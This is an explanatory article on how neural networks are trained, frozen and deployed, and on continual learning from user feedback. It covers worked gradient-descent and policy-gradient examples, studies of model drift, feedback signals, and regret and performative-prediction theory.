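# Training, deployment and continual learning from feedback in deep neural networks

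## How a network is trained, frozen and put to use

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them little by little until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Engineers then usually stop training, save the weights, test the result and release the network to users. The period of use is called deployment, and a network whose weights stay the same throughout it is called a frozen model. Some systems keep changing while people use them, which researchers call continual learning. The effect on performance and safety depends on which part of the system changes and how often.

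### A single step of learning

A single weight means little to a human reader. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples. A modern language model has billions of weights, but the same procedure sets each of them, so an example with one weight is enough to show how it works.

Take a network with a single weight w, which multiplies the input x to give the prediction wx. Let w be 0.5, and let the training data hold one labelled example, that is, an input together with its correct answer: x = 2, label 3. The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low by 2. A loss function turns the error into one number that is larger the worse the prediction:

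loss = ½(wx − 3)² = ½(1 − 3)² = 2

The gradient is the slope of the loss, the rate at which it rises as w rises. Calculus gives it as (wx − 3)x, here −2 × 2 = −4. The minus sign means that a larger w would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a step size chosen in advance. With a step size of 0.1:

new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9

The prediction is now 1.8 and the loss is ½(1.8 − 3)² = 0.72. A second step brings w to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.26, and further steps move w towards 1.5, where the prediction is exactly 3 and the gradient is zero. If the step size in this example is above 0.5, each step overshoots so far that the loss grows.

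In a real network, layers of units feed one another, and an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss to find its slope with respect to every weight at once. Each training step usually averages these slopes over a batch of examples. Because all examples share the same weights, a step that improves the answer to one can worsen the answer to another. This causes catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

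A network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers divide their data into three sets before training. They compute gradients only on the training set. They use the validation set to compare step sizes and network designs, and to choose the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. This choice favours checkpoints that happen to suit the validation data, so developers report performance on a test set that they keep aside until the end.

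Test results are a good guide to a model's performance in use if the deployed weights are the ones the developers tested and users' inputs resemble the test data. Freezing the model ensures only the first condition. When inputs in use differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift, a model can start to fail even though its weights have not changed. This is the basic argument for letting a model continue to learn after deployment.

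In deployment, the network performs only the forward half of the calculation. Suppose the developers freeze the small network at w = 1.5 and a user enters x = 4. The network outputs 6. The request includes no label, the software computes no loss or gradient, and w is still 1.5 for the next user.

### The same scheme in language models

A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, goes through more stages. In pretraining, developers run it over a very large body of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a fragment of a word), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) points out that nobody has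 to write labels, because the next word in the text is the right answer.

Pretraining produces a network that continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers next fine-tune it by continuing gradient descent on a smaller collection of requests with good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Much of the safety training, which aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave honestly, happens in these later stages.

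Nearly all training happens before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a user who tells a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The chatbot's developer releases a checkpoint. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tells its customers that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change.

A chatbot's behaviour can vary even when its weights are frozen. Anthropic warns that the software around the weights, such as the router that directs requests and the classifiers that screen them, can change and cause minor differences in behaviour. Two identical requests may also get different wording, because a chatbot normally picks each word by a random draw from the model's probabilities, even though those probabilities are identical or nearly identical each time the model processes the same text.

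### What developers gain from the separation

Training a network before release lets developers choose, filter and balance the data and inspect its effect on the model. Transformer notes that if a model updated itself on every piece of user feedback, hostile users could easily push it towards racist output. Letta, a company that builds memory software for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools), says that ordinary training takes careful curation and human evaluation, which nobody can repeat each time an agent needs to learn something.

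The separation also gives testers a fixed model to examine. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released checkpoint accumulates: a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Each applies to one specific set of weights, so the paper argues that the main obstacle to learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not computing time. This emphasis supports the paper's own proposal, a method for avoiding that loss, but the list describes ordinary practice well.

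The other benefit is rollback. OpenAI lists dated versions of the same model, such as GPT-4o from August and November 2024, and a customer who finds the later one worse can return to the earlier one until its shutdown date. Letta doubts that this would work for models that learn in use, because modern models are too large to store a copy for each new piece of knowledge. Whether storage is an obstacle depends on the number of copies. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving one shared model every hour would take roughly 1.3 terabytes a day, which a large company can afford, but a full copy for each of a million users would take 54 petabytes. Engineers can reduce the storage needed per user with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen base model. Transformer compares the memory needed for one adapter in the best-known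 technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), to that of a short phone video.

However, a frozen model goes out of date. According to Anthropic, the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.5 run to July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only up to January 2025. A frozen model also does not learn from its own work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) objects that an agent that solves a hard request today starts from zero when the same request returns tomorrow.

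### How often the weights change

Developers have answered this with many different schedules. The strictest leaves a model unchanged from release to retirement. The large chatbot companies leave each version unchanged but replace versions quickly. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported the arrival of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Palazzolo counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a single month in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*. Because that count covers three companies, it is weak evidence of how often any one model gets a successor.

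Records of use can provide training data for such a cycle. A blog post, *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, describes a hypothetical company that collects successful coding sessions, adds them to the fine-tuning data and releases a new model every month. Each release would still be a frozen model, and the company could test it fully before release.

That room shrinks when updates come daily or hourly. The main example is Tab, the model that suggests code in Cursor's editor. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, reports that Cursor updates it several times a day. Letta treats Tab as the one notable exception to the rule that production models stay frozen, but adds that it learns for its users as a group, not for each user separately, and on the narrow task of short completions. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no laboratory had released a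 general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

Some research designs go further and keep changing a network's weights after it is put to use. Google's Titans architecture, which Transformer describes, attaches a small memory network to a large frozen one and updates the small network's weights in real time when it receives unexpected input. A later Google method, the subject of Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, alternates between use and a scheduled offline phase called "sleep". During use, the system holds new information in fast short-term components. During sleep, it moves that information into long-term weights and then trains on examples it has generated. The method follows training rules set by people, and as of October 2026 it was published research with no announced product.

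Weights can also be changed after training without gradient descent. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-weight model edited some of its own weights directly, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and five of the eight sessions in its second protocol ended with the edit withdrawn. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Still, the experiment suggests that the separation between training and use is an engineering decision and could change.

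### Learning without touching the weights

Much of what looks like learning in today's products does not change the model's weights. A language model computes its answer from its weights and its context, which is the text it is given, so new context can change the answer. Developers add information to the context in several ways, which differ mainly in how long the information lasts.

| Where the new information sits | How it gets there | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
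|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including adapters | Training or direct editing | Until the weights change again | Restore an earlier checkpoint |
| Context window | The user's messages, attached files and the model's own output | Until the session ends or the window is full | Start a new session |
| Document retrieval | Software searches a collection and copies relevant passages into the context | As long as the document stays in the collection | Remove or replace the document |
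| Saved text memory | The system writes notes about past sessions and supplies them in later ones | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note | Edit or delete the note |

A chatbot that remembers a user's job from last week is normally drawing on saved text. *Learning on the Job*, a paper from The Memory Company, describes a system built on this principle. A frozen model works through tasks, and after each one the system condenses the outcome, or a correction, into short written rules that it can look up later. Success rates rose as the rules accumulated, but stayed flat for the same model without them. The paper also reports that two different models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, each did better with the other's rules than with no rules, whereas weights cannot be transferred this way between different networks.

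Letta argues that text also makes a system easier to supervise, because people can read the text, compare versions and delete bad entries. Letta is a vendor, but it also concedes in *Towards agents that learn* that language models do not reliably write notes that are useful for future tasks, so the memory of a long-running agent can decay.

### What counts as continual learning

Researchers disagree on whether saving text counts as continual learning. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) traces the term to work by Ring in 1994 and defines the field as the study of systems that learn incrementally over time without forgetting what they knew. The field is also called lifelong learning or incremental learning. In the usual experiment, a network trains on separate datasets one after another, and no user needs to be involved. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian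 Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes online learning as the special case where every dataset holds one example.

Some authors reserve the term "continual learning" for changes inside the network. Wilf-Townsend defines it as a model's capacity to update its encoded information after training, from what it encounters in use. Byrnes gives the fullest argument for a narrow definition in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He says that "real" continual learning permanently changes weights and can build new concepts, whereas a database only keeps track of information. He imagines a language model whose training text contains no linear algebra, with a textbook on the subject placed in its context. The model writes each word in one pass through a limited number of layers, and in that pass it would have to work out matrices, then matrix multiplication, then whatever builds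 on those. He argues that writing notes to itself would not help, because it would have to decipher the notes in the same way. A commenter replies that a model could learn to write explanations that later passes grasp quickly. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, and he has no opinion on whether a model with a database counts as "continual learning" without the qualifier "real".

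Others say continual learning can happen through text instead of weight updates. In *Panini*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026) describe continual learning "in token space". The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though its author had not reviewed the literature thoroughly.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) ran the same tests on updates to a model's prompt and updates to its weights, defining continual learning broadly enough to cover both, as increasing competence as the world changes. On a small open model, Qwen3-8B, one method that rewrites only the prompt improved by almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when the subject changed to biology, so what a model learns through text can evidently be forgotten too. A method that trains the weights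 while keeping each version close to the last was the only one to finish at or above its starting level on all three subjects tested. On tasks where an agent's own actions changed its surroundings, however, a written playbook and ordinary fine-tuning both beat the unadapted model. The paper concludes that prompts alone fall short in most settings, but this finding is based on a single, fairly small model.

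From here on, continual learning means persistent change to a system's weights or stored memory during deployment, and we specify which one changes each time. A long conversation doesn't count if it is lost when the session ends, nor does a weight change that the software resets before the next input. Cursor's Tab counts because the service changes in response to people's behaviour while they are using it. A successor model with its own name and tests is a new frozen model, even if its training data include records of how people used the old one.

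## How feedback from use becomes a change in the model

Developers let some systems keep learning after release because the world comes to differ from the training data, users differ from one another, and the simulated users available before release imitate real people poorly. Most of the evidence concerns the first reason.

### How quickly frozen models decay

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) was an early systematic test of whether models get worse with age. The team tested four standard types of model, one of them a neural network, on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of thousands of simulated releases, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and compared the model's error at release with its error days, months or years later. Performance got worse with age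 in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the team had left out data with abrupt changes. On the same weather data, the neural network worked well for about a year and then failed sharply, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. The 91% covers only combinations the team chose, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading it as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

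More recent work on deep networks finds that the speed of decay depends heavily on the task. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on data up to a cutoff date and tested them on later periods. One task was to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The larger convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining small local patterns, scored about 93% on portraits from their training period and about 79% on later ones. A much simpler network lost only 7 points, but it started at 69%. *Drift Happens* attributes the larger drop to the stronger networks' reliance on fine details that separate the sexes well in one period but lose their meaning as hairstyles and clothing change.

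Most of the models lost only about 3 points when sorting scientific papers by subject. However, all the models used a language encoder that had already learned much of the later vocabulary in pretraining, so a model really frozen in 2005 would probably have done worse.

Language models answer questions about recent events less accurately than questions about older ones. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 31,510 questions generated from daily news articles. Between January 2020 and December 2024, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice ones. Some of this fall is unsurprising, because questions about events after a model's training data ends test forecasting rather than memory. The study also counted refusals as errors, which pulled two models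 well below the 50% that guessing would give. But most models' accuracy fell even when they were given the article containing the answer, so missing facts do not explain the whole decline.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by predicting a model's future weights. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 30% higher. They then tried to estimate future weights by averaging past checkpoints or extending their trend, but no method consistently did better than using the latest checkpoint.

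A model's predictions can also get worse while one measure of its performance stays fairly good. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital to simulate a system that predicts which children will need a bed. The frozen model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random admitted child above a random child who went home, fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its daily bed error, the difference between the sum of the day's predicted probabilities and the number of admissions, rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, at a hospital that admits about 38 children from the emergency department a day. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but it had begun to underestimate how many would be admitted.

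*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a similar simulation, found that AUROC and error diverged even more. The frozen model's AUROC was slightly higher after release than in training, while its daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 was measured on the model's training data, which exaggerates the rise.

Retraining recovered much of the lost performance in these studies, even when it was not continuous. At the Perth hospital, the average bed error was 7.69 for the frozen model, 2.73 with monthly retraining and 2.57 with weekly retraining. The difference between monthly and weekly retraining was not statistically significant. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports that the AUROC of a classifier of questions on the forum network Stack Exchange fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, and that retraining every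 quarter recovered much of the loss.

These results strongly support using fresh data, but give weaker support for learning from users' reactions. The hospital model improved because the hospital knows which children it admitted, whereas a thumbs-up on an answer about an election does not show who won.

### Why simulated users are not enough

The argument for learning from real people is stronger when the model's task is to work with a person. Developers often train and test agents against a second language model that plays the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it.

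Two studies of customer-service tasks found that simulated users differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative and rated the agent too kindly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulations were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English. An agent tuned on such simulations may therefore serve some groups worse than its test results suggest.

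### When freezing is the better choice

Freezing a model does little harm when its inputs hardly change. In experiments by Vela and colleagues, some models of patient traffic and weather kept almost the same error for several years. The value of old knowledge also varies by subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated language models month by month on 114 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024. Mixing older pages into each update helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a long-established programming library, but hurt with PyTorch, a younger library whose documentation changes faster.

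Retraining also has a price. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh it against the price of errors and derive an upper limit on how often retraining can pay off:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L)

T is the number of periods ahead. α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. L is the most the error rate can change when the training data is one period newer. If the right-hand side is below 1, the developer should not retrain at all.

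Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions a month, each error costs $20, and retraining costs $30,000. Then α is 30,000 / 20,000 = 1.5. If a month of newer data changes the error rate by at most one percentage point, L is 0.01, and over a year the limit is 12 − √150, which is slightly below zero. As a rough check, retraining after six months could cut the error rate by at most 6 points for the remaining six months, which would save about $7,200, less than the $30,000 cost of retraining.

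The formula leaves out the chance that the new version is worse in some unexpected way. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare and other high-risk fields have preferred to avoid automatic retraining because it can cause forgetting or result in poorer settings. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a drop in performance before deciding to retrain. If a laboratory has changed its scanner, for example, adjusting the scanner may be safer than retraining the model to compensate.

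Slow or unreliable feedback is another reason to freeze the model's weights. If the correct answer takes a year to arrive and the inputs change every six months, each update fits the model to conditions that have already passed. If many of the answers are wrong, more frequent updates only make the model learn the errors sooner.

### From an interaction to a training example

When developers decide to learn from use, they start with a log. A useful entry records the input, the reply, the time, the model version and the probability that version assigned to the reply. The system then checks for a feedback signal. There are four common kinds.

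| Feedback signal | Example | What it usually becomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | The user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | A reward of 1 or 0 | Few users rate, and they may not be typical |
| Correction | The user rewrites a sentence | A label or a preference pair | It takes effort, and the user may be wrong |
| Implicit behaviour | The user keeps the suggested code or repeats the request | A reward | A user may keep bad code without reading it |
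| Later outcome | A laboratory test confirms or refutes a prediction | A label or a reward | It arrives late and may have other causes |

Developers often combine several signals. Composer's training draws on what users do with its edits. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

A label is the simplest form of feedback to learn from, because the system can train on it exactly as it did before release. For example, a user's corrected sentence can serve as the target text.

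A preference pair is two replies to the same request, one of which the user liked better. Products collect pairs by showing two answers side by side, or by treating a user's edited version of a draft as preferred to the original. A pair does not show that either reply was good. A common method gives each reply a score s and models the chance that a person prefers the first as 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a first score that is higher by 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the choices people made.

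A reward is a number attached to one reply. It doesn't include the right answer or a comparison with another reply, so the system needs a different rule to learn from it.

Developers should test an updated checkpoint before releasing it. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a cautious way of doing this for a tool that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. As laboratory results come in, monitoring software recalculates four performance measures and raises an alert if any falls below its target. The team retrains the model every six months, or immediately after an alert, but releases the new version only if it matches or beats the current one on recent data that neither has trained on. Cursor, by contrast, goes from collecting data to releasing a tested checkpoint in about five hours.

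### The policy-gradient rule

The basic rule for learning from rewards is to move the weights in the direction of

the expected value of (r − b) ∇log π(a|x)

Here x is the input, such as a user's question, a is the action, such as a reply, and π(a|x) is the probability that the current model gives reply a to input x. r is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, so ∇log π(a|x) is the direction that makes reply a more likely. The expected value is the average over the inputs users send and the replies the current model gives. A reply becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it.

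The rule follows from the gradient of the average reward. For one input x, the average reward is the sum of π(a|x) times r over all possible replies a, so its gradient is the sum of r∇π(a|x). Since ∇π equals π∇log π, that sum is the average of r∇log π(a|x) over replies drawn from the model. A system can therefore estimate the gradient from its logged replies and rewards, without trying every possible reply. Subtracting the baseline b from r leaves the average unchanged, because probabilities add up to 1 and the average of ∇log π is therefore zero. A sensible baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

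Suppose a model has two possible replies to a common question. Reply A is short, and 60% of users approve of it. Reply B is long, and 80% approve. The model has a score for each reply and chooses B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A)). Both scores start at 0, so this probability starts at 0.5. An approval counts as a reward of 1 and a disapproval as 0, so the average reward starts at 0.7, which serves as the baseline.

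When the model gives reply B, ∇log π is +0.5 for B's score and −0.5 for A's. When it gives reply A, the signs are reversed. The expected change in B's score with a step size of 1 is therefore

0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) × (−0.5) = 0.05

A's score falls by the same amount. The gap between the scores is now 0.1, and the probability of B is 1 / (1 + e^−0.1), or about 52.5%.

Each step changes the model only slightly, but always in the same direction, because users continue to approve of reply B more often. After about 33 steps the model gives reply B 90% of the time, and after about 270 steps, 99% of the time. By then average approval has risen only from 70% to just under 80%, but the model has almost stopped giving the other reply, which most users also liked. If the approval rates were 79% and 80%, the share of B replies would still approach 100%, but more slowly. A modest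 preference among users can therefore lead the model to give one reply almost every time.

Developers can limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is 0.2 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, B settles at 73%. That limit holds only while the penalty is measured from the same starting model. If developers measure it from the latest release each time, B can reach 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over four successive releases.

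Real updates are also much noisier than the expected step. Learning from a single user who saw reply B would raise the probability of B from 50% to 57% if the user approved, or lower it to 33% if they disapproved. Averaging over many interactions brings the step close to its expected value, which is why Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to make progress.

### Partial, late and outdated feedback

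Some feedback depends on what the model did. A user who sees reply B gives no opinion on reply A, and a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never find out whether the payment was honest. A label, by contrast, shows what the model should have done, whatever it did. The hospital in Perth, for example, learns whether each child was admitted, regardless of the model's prediction.

This makes a strong habit hard to reverse. Once the model gives reply B 99% of the time, only one user in a hundred sees reply A, and the expected step is about 25 times smaller than it was at 50%. If users' tastes then switched, so that 80% approved of A and 60% of B, the model would need roughly another 270 steps to return to an even split. A system that learns in use to keep up with change can therefore be slow to adapt to it. The usual remedy is exploration, which means giving less favoured replies some of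 the time, though some users then get a reply that past feedback suggests they will like less.

The policy-gradient rule also assumes on-policy data, meaning replies from the version of the model that is now learning. Suppose the current model gives reply B 90% of the time, but the log comes from an older version that chose evenly between the two replies. The correct expected step would raise B's score by 0.018. Applying the rule to the old log without correction, with the baseline still at 0.7, raises it by 0.05, nearly three times the correct amount. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that, for Composer, training on older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

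The standard correction multiplies each logged example by the reply's current probability divided by its old probability. Here the weights are 1.8 for B and 0.2 for A, and the step returns to 0.018. The correction works less well for long replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new version makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the reply gets a weight of about 145, and a few such examples can dominate the update.

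Delay makes data outdated. Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, so a five-hour cycle keeps its data on-policy or nearly so. At that pace, a result that arrived after 30 days would be about a model 144 versions old. Longer tasks also make credit harder to assign. If an agent takes 200 actions and the user rejects the final product, the reward does not show which actions were at fault, and the simplest form of the rule makes all of them less likely. However, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result.

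### Where the change is stored

The same feedback can change all the weights, a small adapter or a text memory. This choice determines who feels the effect.

Composer's updates adjust all the weights of a shared model, so everyone's feedback affects everyone's replies. This makes good use of data but serves some users poorly when preferences differ. The approval rates in the example could arise if 40% of users like both replies, 40% like only the long one and 20% like only the short one. A shared model that cannot distinguish these users moves towards the long reply, and those who like only the short one almost never get an answer they like.

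An adapter can give each user or organisation a separate set of changes. In low-rank adaptation, developers freeze a large table of weights, W, and add the product of two smaller tables, U and V, so the network uses W + UV in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If U has 8 columns and V has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Training changes only U and V, so deleting them restores the original model exactly.

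Adapting a model to each user is difficult because one person provides little data. Distinguishing a kind of reply that users approve of 60% of the time from one they approve of 80% of the time, with reasonable confidence, takes about 40 ratings of each. A large service could collect those 80 ratings in seconds, but a user who rated one reply a day would need almost three months. Testing is also harder, because a million users with their own adapters have a million slightly different models. An adapter for each company or profession is a compromise, and Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

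A text memory needs no gradient. A single saved correction, such as "keep it short", may be enough where an adapter would need dozens of ratings. The correction works only if the software retrieves it at the right moment and the model follows it. Text memory suits preferences and facts better than skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a faint pattern in a scan.

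## What theory can guarantee for fixed and for changing models

Developers who test a model before release want the results to hold in use. For a frozen model, a short statistical argument guarantees this within a known margin of error. The argument no longer applies once the weights or the stored memory change. Theories of changing models either guarantee less or cover only simple models.

### The guarantee for a fixed model

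Suppose a team runs a frozen model on n test cases and counts its mistakes. The share of cases it gets wrong is the measured error. The true error is the chance that it gets a new case from the same source wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the two can be far apart:

chance that they differ by t or more ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 10,000 independent test cases, the right-hand side is 5% when t is 0.0136, so the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence. If the model gets 300 of the 10,000 cases wrong, the measured error is 3% and the team can be fairly sure that the true error is below 4.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula does not include the number of weights, so the guarantee is equally good for models of any size.

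The guarantee assumes that the test cases are independent and that neither the model nor the distribution of inputs changes. Distribution shift breaks the assumption about inputs. Changing the weights or a text memory breaks the assumption about the model, even if users keep asking exactly the same questions. Both of these assumptions fail if the model learns from users and also changes what they do.

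A small change in the mix of inputs can raise a model's error only slightly. If 5% of requests are replaced by a new kind and the rest stay the same, the true error can rise by at most 5 percentage points, even if the model gets every new request wrong. Similarly, an update that changes the model's answers to 2% of inputs can change its error by at most 2 points. Developers can estimate that percentage without knowing any correct answers by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. However, they can't do this until the new version exists, and testing the old version does not show how many answers the next update will change.

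Even if both assumptions hold, the bound concerns average error, which is a poor guide to rare harm. If a model gives no harmful replies in 10,000 tests, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers 10 million requests a day could still give 3,000 harmful replies a day. The average is also less relevant when people search for requests that produce harmful replies, because their inputs do not come from the test distribution.

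### Regret: a guarantee for a model that keeps learning

Online learning theory drops both assumptions. It treats learning as a series of T rounds. In each round the learner commits to some weights, then sees the loss for that round and updates the weights. The data can change in any way, and the theory even allows an opponent to choose them. Since nobody can promise a low loss under those conditions, the theory compares the learner with an alternative:

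regret = the learner's total loss − the total loss of the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight

Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that ordinary gradient descent keeps regret at most on the order of √T when the losses are convex. *Gradient descent without a gradient* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) builds on this result. A loss is convex if, for any two settings of the weights, the loss at the halfway point is no higher than the average of the two losses. A bowl-shaped loss is convex, but a loss with two separate valleys is not.

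The proof follows the distance between the learner's weights and the best fixed weights. Whenever the learner does worse than the best fixed weights, convexity ensures that the gradient points it towards them. A learner that starts at most a distance D away can therefore fall behind for only so long. Larger steps cover the distance sooner but overshoot more. If no gradient is larger than G and the step size is η, the two effects add up to

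regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The step size D/(G√T) makes this sum smallest, and the bound becomes DG√T.

Suppose a system predicts every hour what share of a hospital's beds will be full, and its loss is the difference between the prediction and the truth. The prediction is a single number between 0 and 1, so D and G are both 1. After 100 hours the regret is at most 10, or 0.1 per hour. After 10,000 hours, a little over a year, it is at most 100, or 0.01 per hour. However occupancy behaves, the system ends up nearly as good, on average, as the best constant prediction.

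But the best constant prediction may be bad. If the hospital were empty and full in alternate hours, every constant prediction would be wrong by 0.5 on average, and a learner that did no better would have zero regret. The bound also doesn't guarantee that any single decision is good. With a total regret of 100 over 10,000 hours, the system could be completely wrong in 100 hours when the best constant prediction was exactly right. For a system that recommends drug doses, those hours might matter more than average performance.

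The theorem's √T regret guarantee does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex in the weights. For example, a network that outputs w₁w₂x, trained on the input x = 1 with the label 1, has the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is zero when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but ½ at the midpoint, where both are 0, so it is not convex. The gradient at the midpoint is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. If the same example arrives in every round, the learner incurs a loss of ½ each time while the best fixed weights incur none, and regret grows as T/2 instead of √T. Real networks start from random weights and usually avoid such an obvious trap.

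Feedback from users weakens the guarantee further, even for convex losses. Zinkevich's bound assumes that the learner sees the whole loss function after each round, so it can calculate the loss for any other weights. For feedback that reveals only the loss for the reply given, Flaxman and colleagues prove a regret bound of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, reducing average regret to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the √T rate and 100 million at the T^(3/4) rate. The blog post *Online convex optimization at COLT* describes a method by Hazan, Kalai, Kale and Agarwal whose regret grows only logarithmically with T, but under stricter conditions: the first and second derivatives of the losses must be limited, and the learner must have full knowledge of each loss.

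### When a model changes the data it learns from

Regret compares the learner with fixed weights on the data that actually arrived. This comparison makes less sense if the model influences its users, because other weights would have led to other data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) builds a theory for this situation. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Recommendations shape what people buy, and traffic forecasts change the routes people drive.

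Suppose a bookshop's website shows a forecast, θ, of how many copies of a novel it will sell this week. With a forecast of zero it would sell 10 copies, and each copy in the forecast persuades people to buy another ε copies. Each week the shop retrains on the latest sales, so that

θ_next = 10 + εθ

With ε = 0.5 and a first forecast of 0, the next forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. A forecast of 20 produces sales of 20, so further retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. With ε = 1.2, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. In a real shop, the number of readers would eventually limit sales, but by then the forecasts would have little to do with the quality of the novel.

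Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle:

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the weights change by one unit. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive constant γ everywhere. The constant β limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights or the data change. When the condition holds, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. In the bookshop example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5, the distance from 20 halves each week.

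Retraining can fail if any part of the condition does not hold. For a convex loss that is not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining switches the model's parameter between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data.

Smaller steps can prevent some of these failures. Suppose people avoid whatever the forecast calls popular, so that ε is −1.2. With full retraining, the forecast swings more widely each week, but if the shop moves it only halfway to its retrained value, it settles at about 4.5. Half steps don't help when ε is +1.2, because every step still goes in the wrong direction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a version of retraining that takes smaller steps and adds a penalty to prevent large jumps.

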